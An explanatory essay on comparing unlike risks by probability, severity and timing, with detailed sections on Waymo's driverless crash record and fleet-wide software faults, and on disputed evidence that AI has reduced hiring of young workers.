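# Ranking the harms of self-driving vehicles and job automation against advanced AI and climate change by probability, severity and timing

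## What probability, severity and timing mean when the risks are unlike

Risk ranking means putting dangers in order so that money and attention go first to the ones that matter most. Governments rank risks when they plan for emergencies, and charitable foundations do it when they choose causes to fund. Ranking is fairly easy when the dangers are similar, such as two bad road junctions. It is much harder when someone has one budget for four risks as different as crashes by self-driving vehicles, jobs lost to automation, climate change and a catastrophe from advanced AI.

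Self-driving vehicles, like other vehicles, sometimes hit people. Analysts can calculate a crash rate per mile by dividing the number of crashes by the distance driven. The harm from job automation is lost employment or lower pay. Economists measure the change in employment, but they have to separate the effect of automation from everything else that changes employment at the same time.

Climate change is the warming caused by human greenhouse gas emissions, and it kills people through heat, floods and other hazards. Death certificates rarely list warming as a cause, so researchers estimate the share of deaths due to it, which is called attribution. Advanced AI means AI systems, including ones that do not exist yet, that match or exceed people at most intellectual work. The harm considered here is a catastrophe that could include human extinction. No such catastrophe has happened, so the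 only numbers are forecasts.

These risks are hard to compare partly because the word "risk" has several meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) lists five common ones, including an unwanted event (lung cancer), the cause of such an event (smoking) and the probability of the event. A list that has "climate change" next to "fatal crashes" mixes a cause with an event, and a cause can be given a probability of harm only after someone specifies the harm.

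Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, reduced risk analysis to three questions that analysts still use: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each answer is a triplet of a scenario, its probability and its damage, and the risk is the whole set of triplets. The questions cover probability and severity, but timing has to be added separately, because two scenarios with the same probability and damage can leave very different amounts of time to prevent them.

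### Probability

Probability is the chance that a stated outcome occurs within a stated period. Unless both are specified, a percentage means little, because a 10% chance of a fatal crash could refer to one car over its lifetime or to a large fleet over a weekend.

Forecasters use different periods, and comparing their figures takes a conversion. Suppose, to invent a case, that a chemical plant has a 2% chance of exploding in any given year. Its chance of getting through one year safely is 98%. Its chance of getting through ten years is 0.98 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 0.817. The remainder, about 18.3%, is the chance of at least one explosion in the decade. With a yearly probability p and n years, the cumulative probability P is

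P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

The answer is a little below the 20% that comes from adding up the years, because addition counts a decade with two explosions twice.

The same calculation applies to home buyers on a flood plain. A "100-year flood" has a 1% chance of happening in any given year but a 26% chance of happening at least once during a 30-year mortgage, according to *We had a "100-year flood" two years in a row*, a US Geological Survey page for the general public.

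The formula assumes that p stays the same and that one year's outcome doesn't affect the next. Even for rivers this is an approximation, since new buildings and a changing climate alter the odds. For a new technology it can be badly wrong. When p varies, we can multiply the chances of getting through each year safely, then subtract the result from 1. Suppose the plant is safe for five years while its pipes are new, then has a 4% chance of exploding in each of the next five. The ten-year probability of an explosion is 18.5%, almost the same as before, but the owners now have five years to replace the pipes before the risk begins.

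### Frequencies and judgements

The flood figure comes from records. USGS runs more than 7,500 gauges on American rivers, and its hydrologists estimate the chance of a given flood from each year's highest flow at a gauge. Kaplan and Garrick call this kind of number a frequency, meaning the result of repeated trials. They reserve "probability" for a measure of how confident a person is, given what that person knows.

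One way to measure confidence is to imagine a basket of coupons numbered from 1 to 1,000. If someone is as confident that a horse will win tomorrow as they would be of drawing a number no higher than 632 while blindfolded, they can give the horse a 0.632 probability of winning. This scale also works for events that happen only once or have never happened.

Most writing on risk uses "probability" for both measured frequencies and judgements, which is harmless as long as the writer states where the number came from. The line between the two is also blurred. Hydrologists are 90% sure that the 1% flood on the Big Piney River in Missouri (the level with a 1% chance of being reached in any year) lies between 20.6 and 22.85 feet, and they would be less sure with a shorter record. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts the failure rate of a well-tried component with experts' estimates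 for a new type of component. An estimate for a self-driving fleet that has covered few miles falls between these, and a forecast about advanced AI is almost entirely judgement.

In *Existential Risks* (2002), a paper on threats to humanity's survival or future, the philosopher Nick Bostrom takes probability to be the best current subjective estimate. He recalls that before the first atomic test, some people worried that the bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have done so, but Bostrom counts the risk as real at the time because nobody could yet rule it out. On this view, the probability of a disaster can fall to zero just because people learn more. Bostrom also compares his subjective estimates to betting odds, but points out that nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will die out. For the same reason, nobody can grade forecasters of extinction on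 the results of those forecasts, only on their record on smaller questions.

Kaplan and Garrick think judgements still belong in a ranking, since people who lack data have nothing else to go on. That seems right, but the judgements remain imprecise. Decision theorists often show this by giving an interval, such as "between 0.1 and 0.4", instead of a single figure. Guidance from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, goes further. *The concept of risk in the IPCC Sixth Assessment Report* (Reisinger, Howden and colleagues, 2020) lets authors describe a risk without a number, provided that they give some sense of the nature and degree of the uncertainty. A 1% judgement can be compared with a 1% flood, but the comparison should include the judgement's range and the names of the people who hold it.

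### Severity, and the lack of a common unit

Severity is how much harm an outcome does, measured in a stated unit such as deaths, lost income or lost years of healthy life. In older work, Bostrom divides the size of a risk into scope (how many people are at risk), intensity (how badly each would suffer) and probability. Scope and intensity together make up severity. In his grid of scope against intensity, harm is "endurable" if people can recover or cope, and "terminal" if they die or permanently lose most of what they hoped to do with their lives.

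| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | A stolen car | A fatal car crash |
| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | An existential risk |

Bostrom's paper includes examples similar to all four risks. It names a fatal crash, and its closest example to mass job loss is a national recession. Bostrom counts moderate global warming as endurable, but he lists runaway warming, along with a badly programmed superintelligence, among the ways intelligent life might end. Climate change therefore belongs in two different cells, depending on the outcome being considered.

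The grid handles one outcome at a time, so it is a poor guide to harms that recur. Each fatal crash is a personal disaster, but enough crashes in a year will do more harm than many local disasters. The severity of a continuing harm has to be a total over a period.

The harms also come in different units. Suppose one danger kills ten people a year and another deprives ten thousand people of a year's wages. Anyone who ranks one above the other has set an exchange rate between lives and wages, even if they haven't stated it. Ranking by deaths alone gives the lost wages no weight. It also misses some of the worst outcomes in Bostrom's grid, such as permanent enslavement, which he classes as terminal even though its victims may live for decades.

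Analysts have tried to find a single scale. Engineers often convert everything into money. TU Delft's textbook chapter *Definition of Risk*, for example, expresses expected damage in euros per year. Health researchers use quality-adjusted life years, which count years of life and give less weight to years in poor health. The encyclopedia entry *Risk Ethics* reports the objection that such scales rest on disputed assumptions about value. The objection is strongest for lost freedoms, because economists can look up the wage of a lost job but have no comparable figure for a lost vote or for life under constant surveillance.

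Kaplan and Garrick allow the damage to stay in several parts, with deaths in one column and property in another. This is more honest, but it ranks two dangers only when one is at least as bad as the other in every column. Otherwise, the ranking depends on someone's values. *Key Risks across Sectors and Regions*, a chapter of the IPCC's sixth assessment, faces this problem and does not itself judge how important each risk is, because the answer varies between communities and over time.

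### The counterfactual

The harm done by a technology or by warming is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it. The second scenario, called the counterfactual, never takes place. Suppose a self-driving fleet kills ten people over a distance in which human drivers would have killed twelve. Investigators will find ten deaths, but the fleet has saved two lives compared with the counterfactual, and that is the relevant figure when deciding whether to take it off the road.

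The same reasoning applies to a town that loses 1,000 jobs after its factory buys robots. If 700 of those jobs would have gone anyway because customers were switching to imports, automation accounts for 300. The 700 is an estimate, and competent economists may disagree about it.

According to Reisinger and colleagues, the IPCC generally assesses the additional risk that climate change brings, leaving aside risk from pollution, inequality and other pressures. They add that this additional risk can itself depend on those other pressures. For example, a flood of a given height kills more people where more people live on the flood plain. A study that holds the population fixed can get the size of the change in risk wrong, and sometimes even its direction, so Reisinger and colleagues ask authors to state that assumption.

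The counterfactual is hardest to establish for advanced AI. A world without it would avoid its dangers but would also miss any cures for diseases it might have found. Nobody has observed how the world turns out with advanced AI or without it.

### Timing

Timing covers onset (when the harm begins), duration (how long it lasts), reversibility (whether people can undo it) and the time left to prevent it.

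The IPCC chapter treats risks as more severe if they arrive sooner, grow faster or persist. It includes irreversibility in the magnitude of the consequences and has a separate criterion for people's ability to respond. Where to include irreversibility is partly a matter of convention, but analysts should count it only once. If an estimate of severity already includes the harm from a permanent loss in every future year, raising the estimate again because the loss is permanent overstates the risk.

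A harm often ranks high on one of these aspects of timing and low on another. A crash happens now and is over in seconds, but it may cause an irreversible death, although an operator can withdraw a whole fleet quickly. The harm from losing a job also begins at once, and it can last for years, but the person may still find a new job. Some climate harms have begun and others are decades away, and a change in an ecosystem may not reverse for decades or centuries. Studies in the IPCC chapter disagree about how long the economic harm from disasters lasts. Some find that economies recover about two years after a climate-related disaster, and others find that the effects of cyclones persist for 15 to 20 years.

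The time left to start preventing a harm is the time until its onset minus the time prevention takes. Suppose a dam will fail in thirty years and a replacement takes twenty-five years to plan and build. The owners have five years to start. If a second danger is due in ten years but takes one year to prevent, there are nine years to start. The dam is therefore more urgent, even though its failure is further away.

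Whether people can learn from a first failure also matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of car airbags, which engineers tested on dummies of many sizes before their mass introduction around 1990. The airbags still caused a considerable number of injuries, mostly minor, and engineers studied the real accidents to make the injuries rarer and milder. Bostrom argues that this method is useless against existential risks, since there is no second attempt after the first disaster. If he is right, people would have to act on such a risk before seeing a full example of it. Smaller failures may still give some warning. Bostrom grants this for asteroids, since impacts by smaller bodies help scientists estimate the chance of a very large one, but he thinks most of the serious existential risks have no precedent.

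### Expected loss

The usual way to join probability and severity is to multiply them. Expected loss is the sum, over the possible outcomes, of probability times severity within a stated period:

L = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + … + p_N s_N

Each p is the probability of one outcome within the period, and each s is its severity, with all severities in the same unit. If an explosion at the invented plant would kill 50 people and close the site for good, the expected loss over ten years is 0.183 × 50, or about 9.1 deaths. If the owners rebuilt at once after each explosion and the danger stayed the same, the expected loss would be 10 × 0.02 × 50, or 10 deaths.

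Mathematicians have calculated probability-weighted averages since the 17th century. Defining "risk" as such an average is much more recent, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces it to a 1975 American study of nuclear reactor safety. Some analysts now regard this as the only correct definition, but Kaplan and Garrick call it misleading. Small accidents that are certain to kill ten people in a decade have an expected loss of ten deaths, as does a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident that kills ten thousand. Kaplan and Garrick would instead describe each danger by a curve showing the probability of exceeding each level of damage, and the curves for these two dangers would look very different.

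Their point applies most strongly to events that cannot repeat. An insurer with thousands of policies can rely on the average because its payouts will come close to that average over many years. Human extinction could happen only once, so no later outcomes could balance it out.

The formula also accounts for timing only through the choice of period. A death in the first year counts the same as one in the ninetieth, unless the analyst discounts later harms by giving them less weight. Some people instead solve for the break-even probability, at which an uncertain catastrophe has the same expected loss as a known, continuing harm. Governments often plot likelihood against impact on a grid called a risk matrix instead of multiplying them.

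None of these methods can include a scenario that nobody has thought of. Kaplan and Garrick propose adding a last category, "other", to the list of scenarios and estimating its probability from whatever evidence there is, including the fact that nothing in that category has happened yet. This category can stay small for road crashes, because most crashes resemble earlier ones, but it may account for most of the risk from a technology that does not exist yet.

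## Self-driving vehicles: a harm that can be counted

Many new cars can steer and control their own speed, but the driver still has to watch the road. Far fewer vehicles, mostly taxis, carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. News reports call both "self-driving", but the safety record of one kind can't be used to judge the other.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, treats driver assistance and automated driving separately. On the car industry's automation scale of 0 to 5, Level 2 is "driver assistance", which the driver must supervise constantly. Levels 3 to 5 are "automated driving systems", which aim to do all the driving under defined conditions, such as on certain streets. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, first issued in 2021, requires companies to report a fatal crash involving either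 type if the system was in use within 30 seconds of the crash.

These reports do not give a reliable death rate for either driver assistance or automated driving. Companies don't have to report how far their vehicles travel, so deaths per mile can't be calculated from the reports. For driver assistance, even the count of deaths is incomplete, because most of the cars are privately owned and a manufacturer may never hear about a crash. A company that receives detailed data from its cars can therefore look more dangerous than one that receives little. The records for automated driving are more complete. *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026) identified 1,493 separate crashes in them between July 2021 and June 2025, and sorted them by collision type but did not break down deaths.

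The risk from driver assistance is therefore poorly known, even though millions of cars have it. The evidence is much better for Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, because Waymo publishes its mileage.

### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo counts the miles its cars drive with no human driver and the crashes it has reported to NHTSA over that distance, including those that were someone else's fault. To compare this record with human driving, it uses police crash records and mileage estimates from the counties where it operates, excluding freeways. It gives more weight to the districts where its taxis drive most, since crash rates are usually higher in dense areas. The table shows the results for crashes with any reported injury, through June 2026.

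| Area | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 |
| All five | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 |

Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. For crashes in which someone was seriously hurt or killed, it reports 95% fewer, or 55 fewer crashes, which implies about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. A count of three is consistent with a long-run average of up to about nine, which would still be 85% below the number expected of human drivers.

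Critics object that most of this evidence comes from Waymo or its partners, and that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance, as Quartz reports. The result also depends on how the human benchmark is calculated. The benchmark is almost three times as high in San Francisco as in Los Angeles, partly because of the weighting. Measured against the Los Angeles benchmark, Waymo's injury rate in San Francisco would still be 73% lower. Waymo also raises the human injury rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to the police. Without that correction, the overall reduction falls from 82% to about 74%.

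The 95% figure may also be inaccurate because Waymo uses police reports to decide whether an injury was serious, and marks the severity as unknown if it can't get the report in time. Only three cases are confirmed, so a few more would change the percentage noticeably.

The result also depends on which human drivers serve as the benchmark. Waymo uses everyone on the road, including drunk drivers and people in old cars with few safety features. That benchmark is fair if a taxi replaces an average driver, but too easy if it replaces a sober professional in a new car. Waymo says that no public data exist for taxi drivers. A study of insurance claims led by the reinsurer Swiss Re with Waymo compared Waymo's taxis with newer cars and found that the taxis had 90% fewer bodily injury claims over 25 million miles.

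*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed paper by Waymo researchers, set out the method using data from 56.7 million miles. The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, over about 50 million driverless miles Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same places, and its injury crash rate was 81% lower. Collision Repair Mag gives the underlying counts as 64 crashes for Waymo and 900,509 for human drivers over about 222 billion miles.

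IIHS found a smaller advantage in San Francisco (35%), and in Austin it found a crash rate 4% higher than that of human drivers. The Austin figure means very little because it rests on about 555,000 miles, over which an average driver would have about two crashes. The San Francisco figure is harder to dismiss. IIHS counted all crashes serious enough to report to the police, so its result is compatible with Waymo's larger reduction in injuries, but it suggests that the advantage is smaller for minor collisions.

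The study's analysis was independent, but Waymo supplied both the crash reports and the mileage. In a letter to NHTSA, IIHS (2026) said it had excluded a quarter of the incidents it examined, for example because a person was driving or no crash had happened. It judged 78% of the rest too minor for human drivers to have reported. IIHS also asked NHTSA to require every company to report its monthly mileage, which would let researchers repeat the analysis for Waymo's competitors.

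Most of Waymo's serious crashes seem to begin with someone else's mistake. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) examined 78 crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag, and in 48 of them another vehicle hit a Waymo from behind. *Rise of the machines*, the IIHS study, found that other drivers rear-end Waymos 40% less often than they rear-end each other, which is evidence against the explanation that Waymos stop too abruptly.

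Excessive caution can still cause harm that the comparison misses. In October 2025 a Waymo took a wrong turn onto a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge and stopped in a traffic lane. A driver who swerved around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Waymo's comparison leaves out crashes like this one, in which nothing touches the Waymo. Police records also omit human-driven vehicles that contribute to a crash without being touched, but people may be less likely than software to stop in a freeway lane.

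The choice of counterfactual also matters in single crashes. On January 23, 2026, a Waymo hit a child who ran into the road near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Thubron's *NHTSA opens investigation into Waymo after robotaxi hits child near school* reports that the car braked from 17 mph to 6 mph before contact, and that Waymo claims an attentive human would have hit her at about 14 mph. The child had got out of a car in a queue and crossed in front of it, according to preliminary findings by federal crash investigators reported in Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). Waymo's claim concerns a driver in the same situation, so it doesn't address whether a careful person would have passed a line of cars outside a school at 17 mph.

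### What 271 million miles can show about deaths

Deaths are much rarer than injuries. The United States had an estimated 36,640 road deaths in 2025, or 1.10 for every 100 million miles driven, according to NHTSA. At that rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over Waymo's 271.3 million miles (2.713 × 1.10 = 2.98). Fox 32 Chicago's *Illinois traffic deaths drop 20% in first half of 2026* (2026) gives a rate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026, which would mean about 2.8 deaths over the same distance.

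With so few deaths expected, luck has a large effect on the record. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a study for the RAND Corporation, worked out how far a fleet would have to drive without a death to show that it was at least as safe as human drivers. Suppose the fleet's death rate is exactly the human rate, p per mile. As with yearly risks, its chance of driving n miles without a death is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance at 5% gives

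n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

Kalra and Paddock used a human death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, a self-driving fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. Even a fleet with half the human death rate would have about a 78% chance of at least one death over that distance, and so of failing this test.

At the 2025 death rate, n is 272 million miles, about a million more than Waymo had driven by the end of June 2026. The lower rate for early 2026 raises n to 294 million. In June, Waymo (2026) reported driving more than 4 million miles a week. At that pace, it would pass both figures by the autumn.

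The result applies only if there have been no deaths, and Waymo's comparison does not show this. It groups deaths with serious injuries, and Waymo says it has too few miles to test deaths alone statistically. None, some or all of its three confirmed serious crashes could have been fatal, while the national rate would give about three deaths. On this evidence, the fleet could be much less deadly than human drivers or about as deadly. A single death would raise the distance needed from 272 million miles to about 431 million.

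The comparison also depends on which deaths are counted. In August 2026 a man died in Dallas after a car hit him and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to police cited in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). Dallas is outside the five areas in Waymo's comparison, but a rule that counts every crash, whoever caused it, would include such a death even though the Waymo may not have been at fault. Counting every vehicle involved in a fatal crash should also raise the human figure above three, because many deaths involve two or more vehicles.

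The national death rate isn't an ideal benchmark either, since it includes rural roads and freeways. Waymo has instead reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation, with its software replacing one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who caused it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is some evidence that the fall in injuries would extend to deaths, but Waymo ran the simulations itself, and a simulation can't include faults nobody has noticed. If a fleet's death rate were near the human one, measuring it to within 20% would take roughly 8.7 billion miles of driving, in which about 96 people would die.

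### The cost of waiting

Human drivers set a low standard. American road deaths in 2025 were the lowest for several years but still came to 100 a day. The World Health Organization's *Global Status Report on Road Safety* (2023) estimated that there were about 1.19 million road deaths worldwide in 2021. Jonathan Adkins, head of GHSA, an association of state highway safety offices, complains in its *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while accepting the human record.

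Kalra and Groves quantified this argument in another RAND study, *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They compared releasing automated vehicles once they are slightly safer than human drivers with waiting until they are nearly perfect. In most of the scenarios they modelled, early release saved more lives, because people keep dying in ordinary crashes during the wait.

Suppose a region has 100 road deaths a year, and driverless cars that are 10% safer than people could take over half of all driving today, saving 5 lives a year. Cars that are 90% safer will be ready in ten years and would save 45 lives a year. Releasing the first cars now would save 50 people who would die if the region waited for the better ones.

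The argument's weak point is its assumption that early release doesn't delay the better cars. Crashes in the first cars could cause a public backlash that holds up the better ones. Each year of delay would mean 40 more deaths (45 instead of 5), so a delay of more than 15 months would outweigh the gain. Experience on the road could also bring the better cars sooner, which would strengthen the case for early release. The argument therefore depends on how engineers learn and how the public reacts, as well as on crash rates. It also requires the first cars to be safer than human drivers, and nobody has yet shown directly that they cause fewer deaths.

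### One fault in a whole fleet

Human drivers mostly make their mistakes separately. If 3,000 drivers each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of picking up a dangerous habit in a given year, about three of them will, and the number will hardly ever exceed ten. If one piece of software runs 3,000 cars and has the same chance of developing a dangerous fault, the average is still three cars a year, but in most years no car has the fault, and about once in a thousand years all of them do.

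A conflict between two sensible rules about school buses affected more than 3,000 Waymo vehicles. Every American state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing. Waymo had also designed its software not to obstruct buses. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* quotes the company's explanation that the software could classify a car waiting for a school bus as obstructing the bus, and then make the car drive on.

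The school district in Austin, Texas, recorded 19 cases of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses, including one in which a student was still in the road, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). Nobody was hurt. Waymo updated the software by November 17, 2025, but the district reported a 20th case by December 1. Waymo announced a formal recall that month. The district told CBS News that Waymo had refused to stop operating while children were getting on and off buses (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025).

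Human error caused another case in Austin on January 12, 2026. A Waymo stopped for a school bus and asked a remote worker in Michigan whether the bus had its signals on. The worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, so human drivers don't reliably stop in this situation either.

On November 9, 2026, NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said the repair was complete, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. A company can in principle correct a fault in every self-driving car overnight, which is impossible with human drivers, but a failed correction also reaches every car. A year after the first investigation, the regulator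 was still unsure whether Waymo's correction had worked.

A weakness shared by a fleet of cars can stay hidden until something affects a whole city. In December 2025, a large power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights. As Thubron describes, Waymo's software followed the standard procedure of treating each junction as a four-way stop, yet clusters of its cars sat motionless at intersections. One stopped car is usually a nuisance, but many stopping at once could delay an ambulance. Waymo's crash figures would not include any resulting death.

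Waymo's comparison also leaves out freeways, where construction zones have caused similar problems. On November 5, 2026, three Waymos drove into the same closed section of a California freeway. Waymo had recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June over the same kind of error, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. California banned the company's driverless cars from its freeways on November 11. Waymo says the recent freeway incidents involved no collisions or injuries.

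The average already includes any injuries these faults caused on surface streets, so the faults don't invalidate it. But they show why a good average is weaker evidence for a fleet than for the same number of human drivers. Past mileage covers only the situations the software has encountered and the versions it was running at the time, and one bad update or unfamiliar event can affect every car on the same day.

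### Probability, severity and timing

At 4 million miles a week, Waymo drives about 208 million miles a year. If its cars were as deadly as the average American driver, the expected number of deaths would be about 2.3 a year, and the probability of at least one would be 90%. If deaths fell by 82%, as injury crashes have, the expected number would be 0.4 and the probability about 34%. Someone will probably die in a crash with a Waymo within a few years even if the cars are very safe, so the first such death will be weak evidence of whether the technology does net harm.

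A typical crash kills or injures a few people at most, and the fleet's present size limits the total. If Waymo's cars were ten times as deadly as human drivers, their crashes would kill about 23 people a year, compared with 36,640 deaths on all American roads. A fault shared across the fleet could concentrate those deaths in a few days, and the limit will rise as fleets grow. Drivers' job losses are a separate harm that belongs under job automation.

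Self-driving cars probably do less harm overall than human drivers. Waymo's cars appear to have prevented injuries on the streets where they operate, and if the 82% reduction applied to deaths, they would save about two lives a year at their current mileage. The same reduction across all American driving would save about 30,000 lives a year, but nobody has tested the cars in enough places to justify that estimate. Some passengers would otherwise have taken a bus or train, which is usually safer than a car, so a self-driving taxi may add risk on those trips.

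The harm has already begun, and each death is permanent, but people can stop the cause quickly. Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that Waymo suspended freeway rides in every market on the same day that California imposed its freeway ban. Repairs take longer, and the freeway incidents of November 2026 came about six months after the first ones. During repairs, regulators can keep the cars off the roads where they fail and let them operate elsewhere.

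## Job automation: a harm whose size and cause are disputed

A taxi driver who loses work to a driverless car is worse off even if the streets become safer. Police and regulators record crashes, but nobody keeps a register of jobs lost to automation, and employers rarely announce a decision not to hire. Economists therefore infer the losses from payrolls, surveys and job advertisements. Most of their recent work concerns generative AI, software such as ChatGPT that writes text and computer code, and they disagree about whether it has put many people out of work.

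### From exposed tasks to lost jobs

Suppose an agency employs ten translators and buys software that halves the time each page takes. All ten are now "exposed" to automation, meaning software can do much of their work. If customers order the same number of pages, the agency needs five translators. If lower prices double the orders, it still needs ten, and if orders triple, it needs fifteen.

An agency that needs only five of its ten translators can dismiss the other five, which economists call displacement. It can also wait for five to retire or leave and not replace them, so that nobody is dismissed but five jobs are no longer open to newcomers. In both cases, lasting unemployment follows only if the people affected don't find other work. A dismissed translator who is teaching French three months later was displaced but is no longer unemployed, though she may earn less.

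Forecasts of "jobs at risk" generally estimate only how many jobs could be automated. Tangermann's *Signs Grow That AI Is Starting to Seriously Bite* repeats a projection by the consultancy McKinsey that 30% of current American jobs could be automated by 2030. To estimate unemployment from that figure, a forecaster would also need to know how many employers will adopt the technology, how much more their customers will buy, and where the displaced workers will go.

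Rost and Stephany (2026), in *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, surveyed managers at 1,435 German firms. The managers expected AI to reduce their hiring over the next two years, especially of beginners. They also expected to hire fewer experienced workers, although Rost and Stephany had predicted an increase. The managers were then asked to imagine a lasting need for extra capacity, for work randomly described as either standardised or requiring judgement and knowledge of the context. Those given the work requiring judgement were less willing to use AI instead of hiring a beginner, by 0.54 points on a five-point scale. These are stated intentions, and large firms are overrepresented in the sample.

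### The gap among young workers

The most discussed evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). They used records from ADP, an American payroll company, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers each month through June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups, from least to most exposed, using ratings of how far a language model could do each of their tasks.

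After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the most exposed jobs therefore ended about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other groups (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81).

Older workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6%. Employers hired fewer young people into exposed jobs, but those already in such jobs did not lose or leave them more often than before.

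The 19% is a gap in young people's employment between two groups of occupations, not the share of jobs that AI has destroyed. Suppose each group employs 100 young people, and ten who would have entered the first group enter the second instead. The groups then have 90 and 110 workers, a gap of 18%, even though nobody is out of work. Some of the real gap may have arisen this way, because employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the sample fell by only 1.9% overall. But employment grew in every older age group, so young people did fall behind.

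Exposed occupations also differ from others in ways unrelated to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several of these differences by comparing occupations that were alike in each respect. The table shows how much more slowly employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. The ranges are calculated from the published standard errors.

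| Difference allowed for | Gap in growth (percentage points) | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 11 to 25 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 | 10 to 26 |
| Suitability for remote work | 15 | 6 to 24 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9 | −1 to 19 |
| All three | 8 | −3 to 19 |

Controlling for education halves the gap, which has two possible explanations. The pandemic may have disrupted recent graduates' education, making employers less keen to hire them for reasons unrelated to AI. Alternatively, AI may be best at the textbook knowledge that graduates bring to a first job, in which case controlling for education removes part of AI's effect. The payroll data can't show which explanation is right.

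The pandemic also complicates the comparison. Exposed occupations gained about 13 points relative to the others by mid-2020, then lost about 30, so part of the fall reversed an earlier boom, and the net loss was about 17 points.

The gap may also be smaller outside ADP's sample, which overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was 13 points in the payroll data but 2 points, within the margin of error, in a large Census Bureau survey. In professional, information and financial services, the two sources nearly agreed, at 23 and 21 points. The decline in young office workers therefore looks real, but the figure for all exposed jobs is doubtful.

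Tucker's *You're (not) Hired* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper that uses government employment records, links greater AI exposure with fewer early-career hires in most sectors. In some of its estimates, the change began around the onset of the pandemic, before ChatGPT's release.

The best evidence that AI plays a part is that the decline in young workers' employment varies with how people use AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records of what people ask Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, to do. Employment of young workers fell most in occupations where people mainly had Claude do tasks for them, and the association weakened steadily with age. There was no similar decline where people mainly used Claude to help with their own work. Weak education or high interest rates wouldn't obviously produce that pattern. Even so, in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for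 Young Workers* (2026), their summary of the paper, they say they can't yet answer definitively whether AI is the cause.

### Remote work as a rival explanation

Many of the jobs that AI can partly do can also be done from home. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, ranked 683 occupations on both measures and found a correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean identical rankings. They argue that remote work makes beginners harder to supervise and slows their learning, so firms hire experienced people instead.

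To test this, Lambert and Schindler collected records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. Analysed separately, AI exposure and suitability for remote work predicted similar falls in the share of new hires who were junior. They then put both into one calculation, which in effect compares occupations with different AI exposure but equal suitability for remote work. In one version, the fall associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in AI exposure shrank from 1.34 percentage points to 0.41, while the figure for remote work shrank only from 1.69 to 1.42.

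They also found that firms which had actually advertised remote or hybrid jobs in 2021 and 2022 later shifted towards experienced workers by about 1 percentage point more than firms with a similar mix of occupations.

The payroll results conflict with this. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of young workers also grew more slowly in jobs that are exposed to AI but hard to do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. When they applied Lambert and Schindler's method to ADP's records, AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of hires. The disagreement therefore probably comes from the data or the definitions. Lambert and Schindler used online résumés and judged seniority partly by position, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues used payrolls and age.

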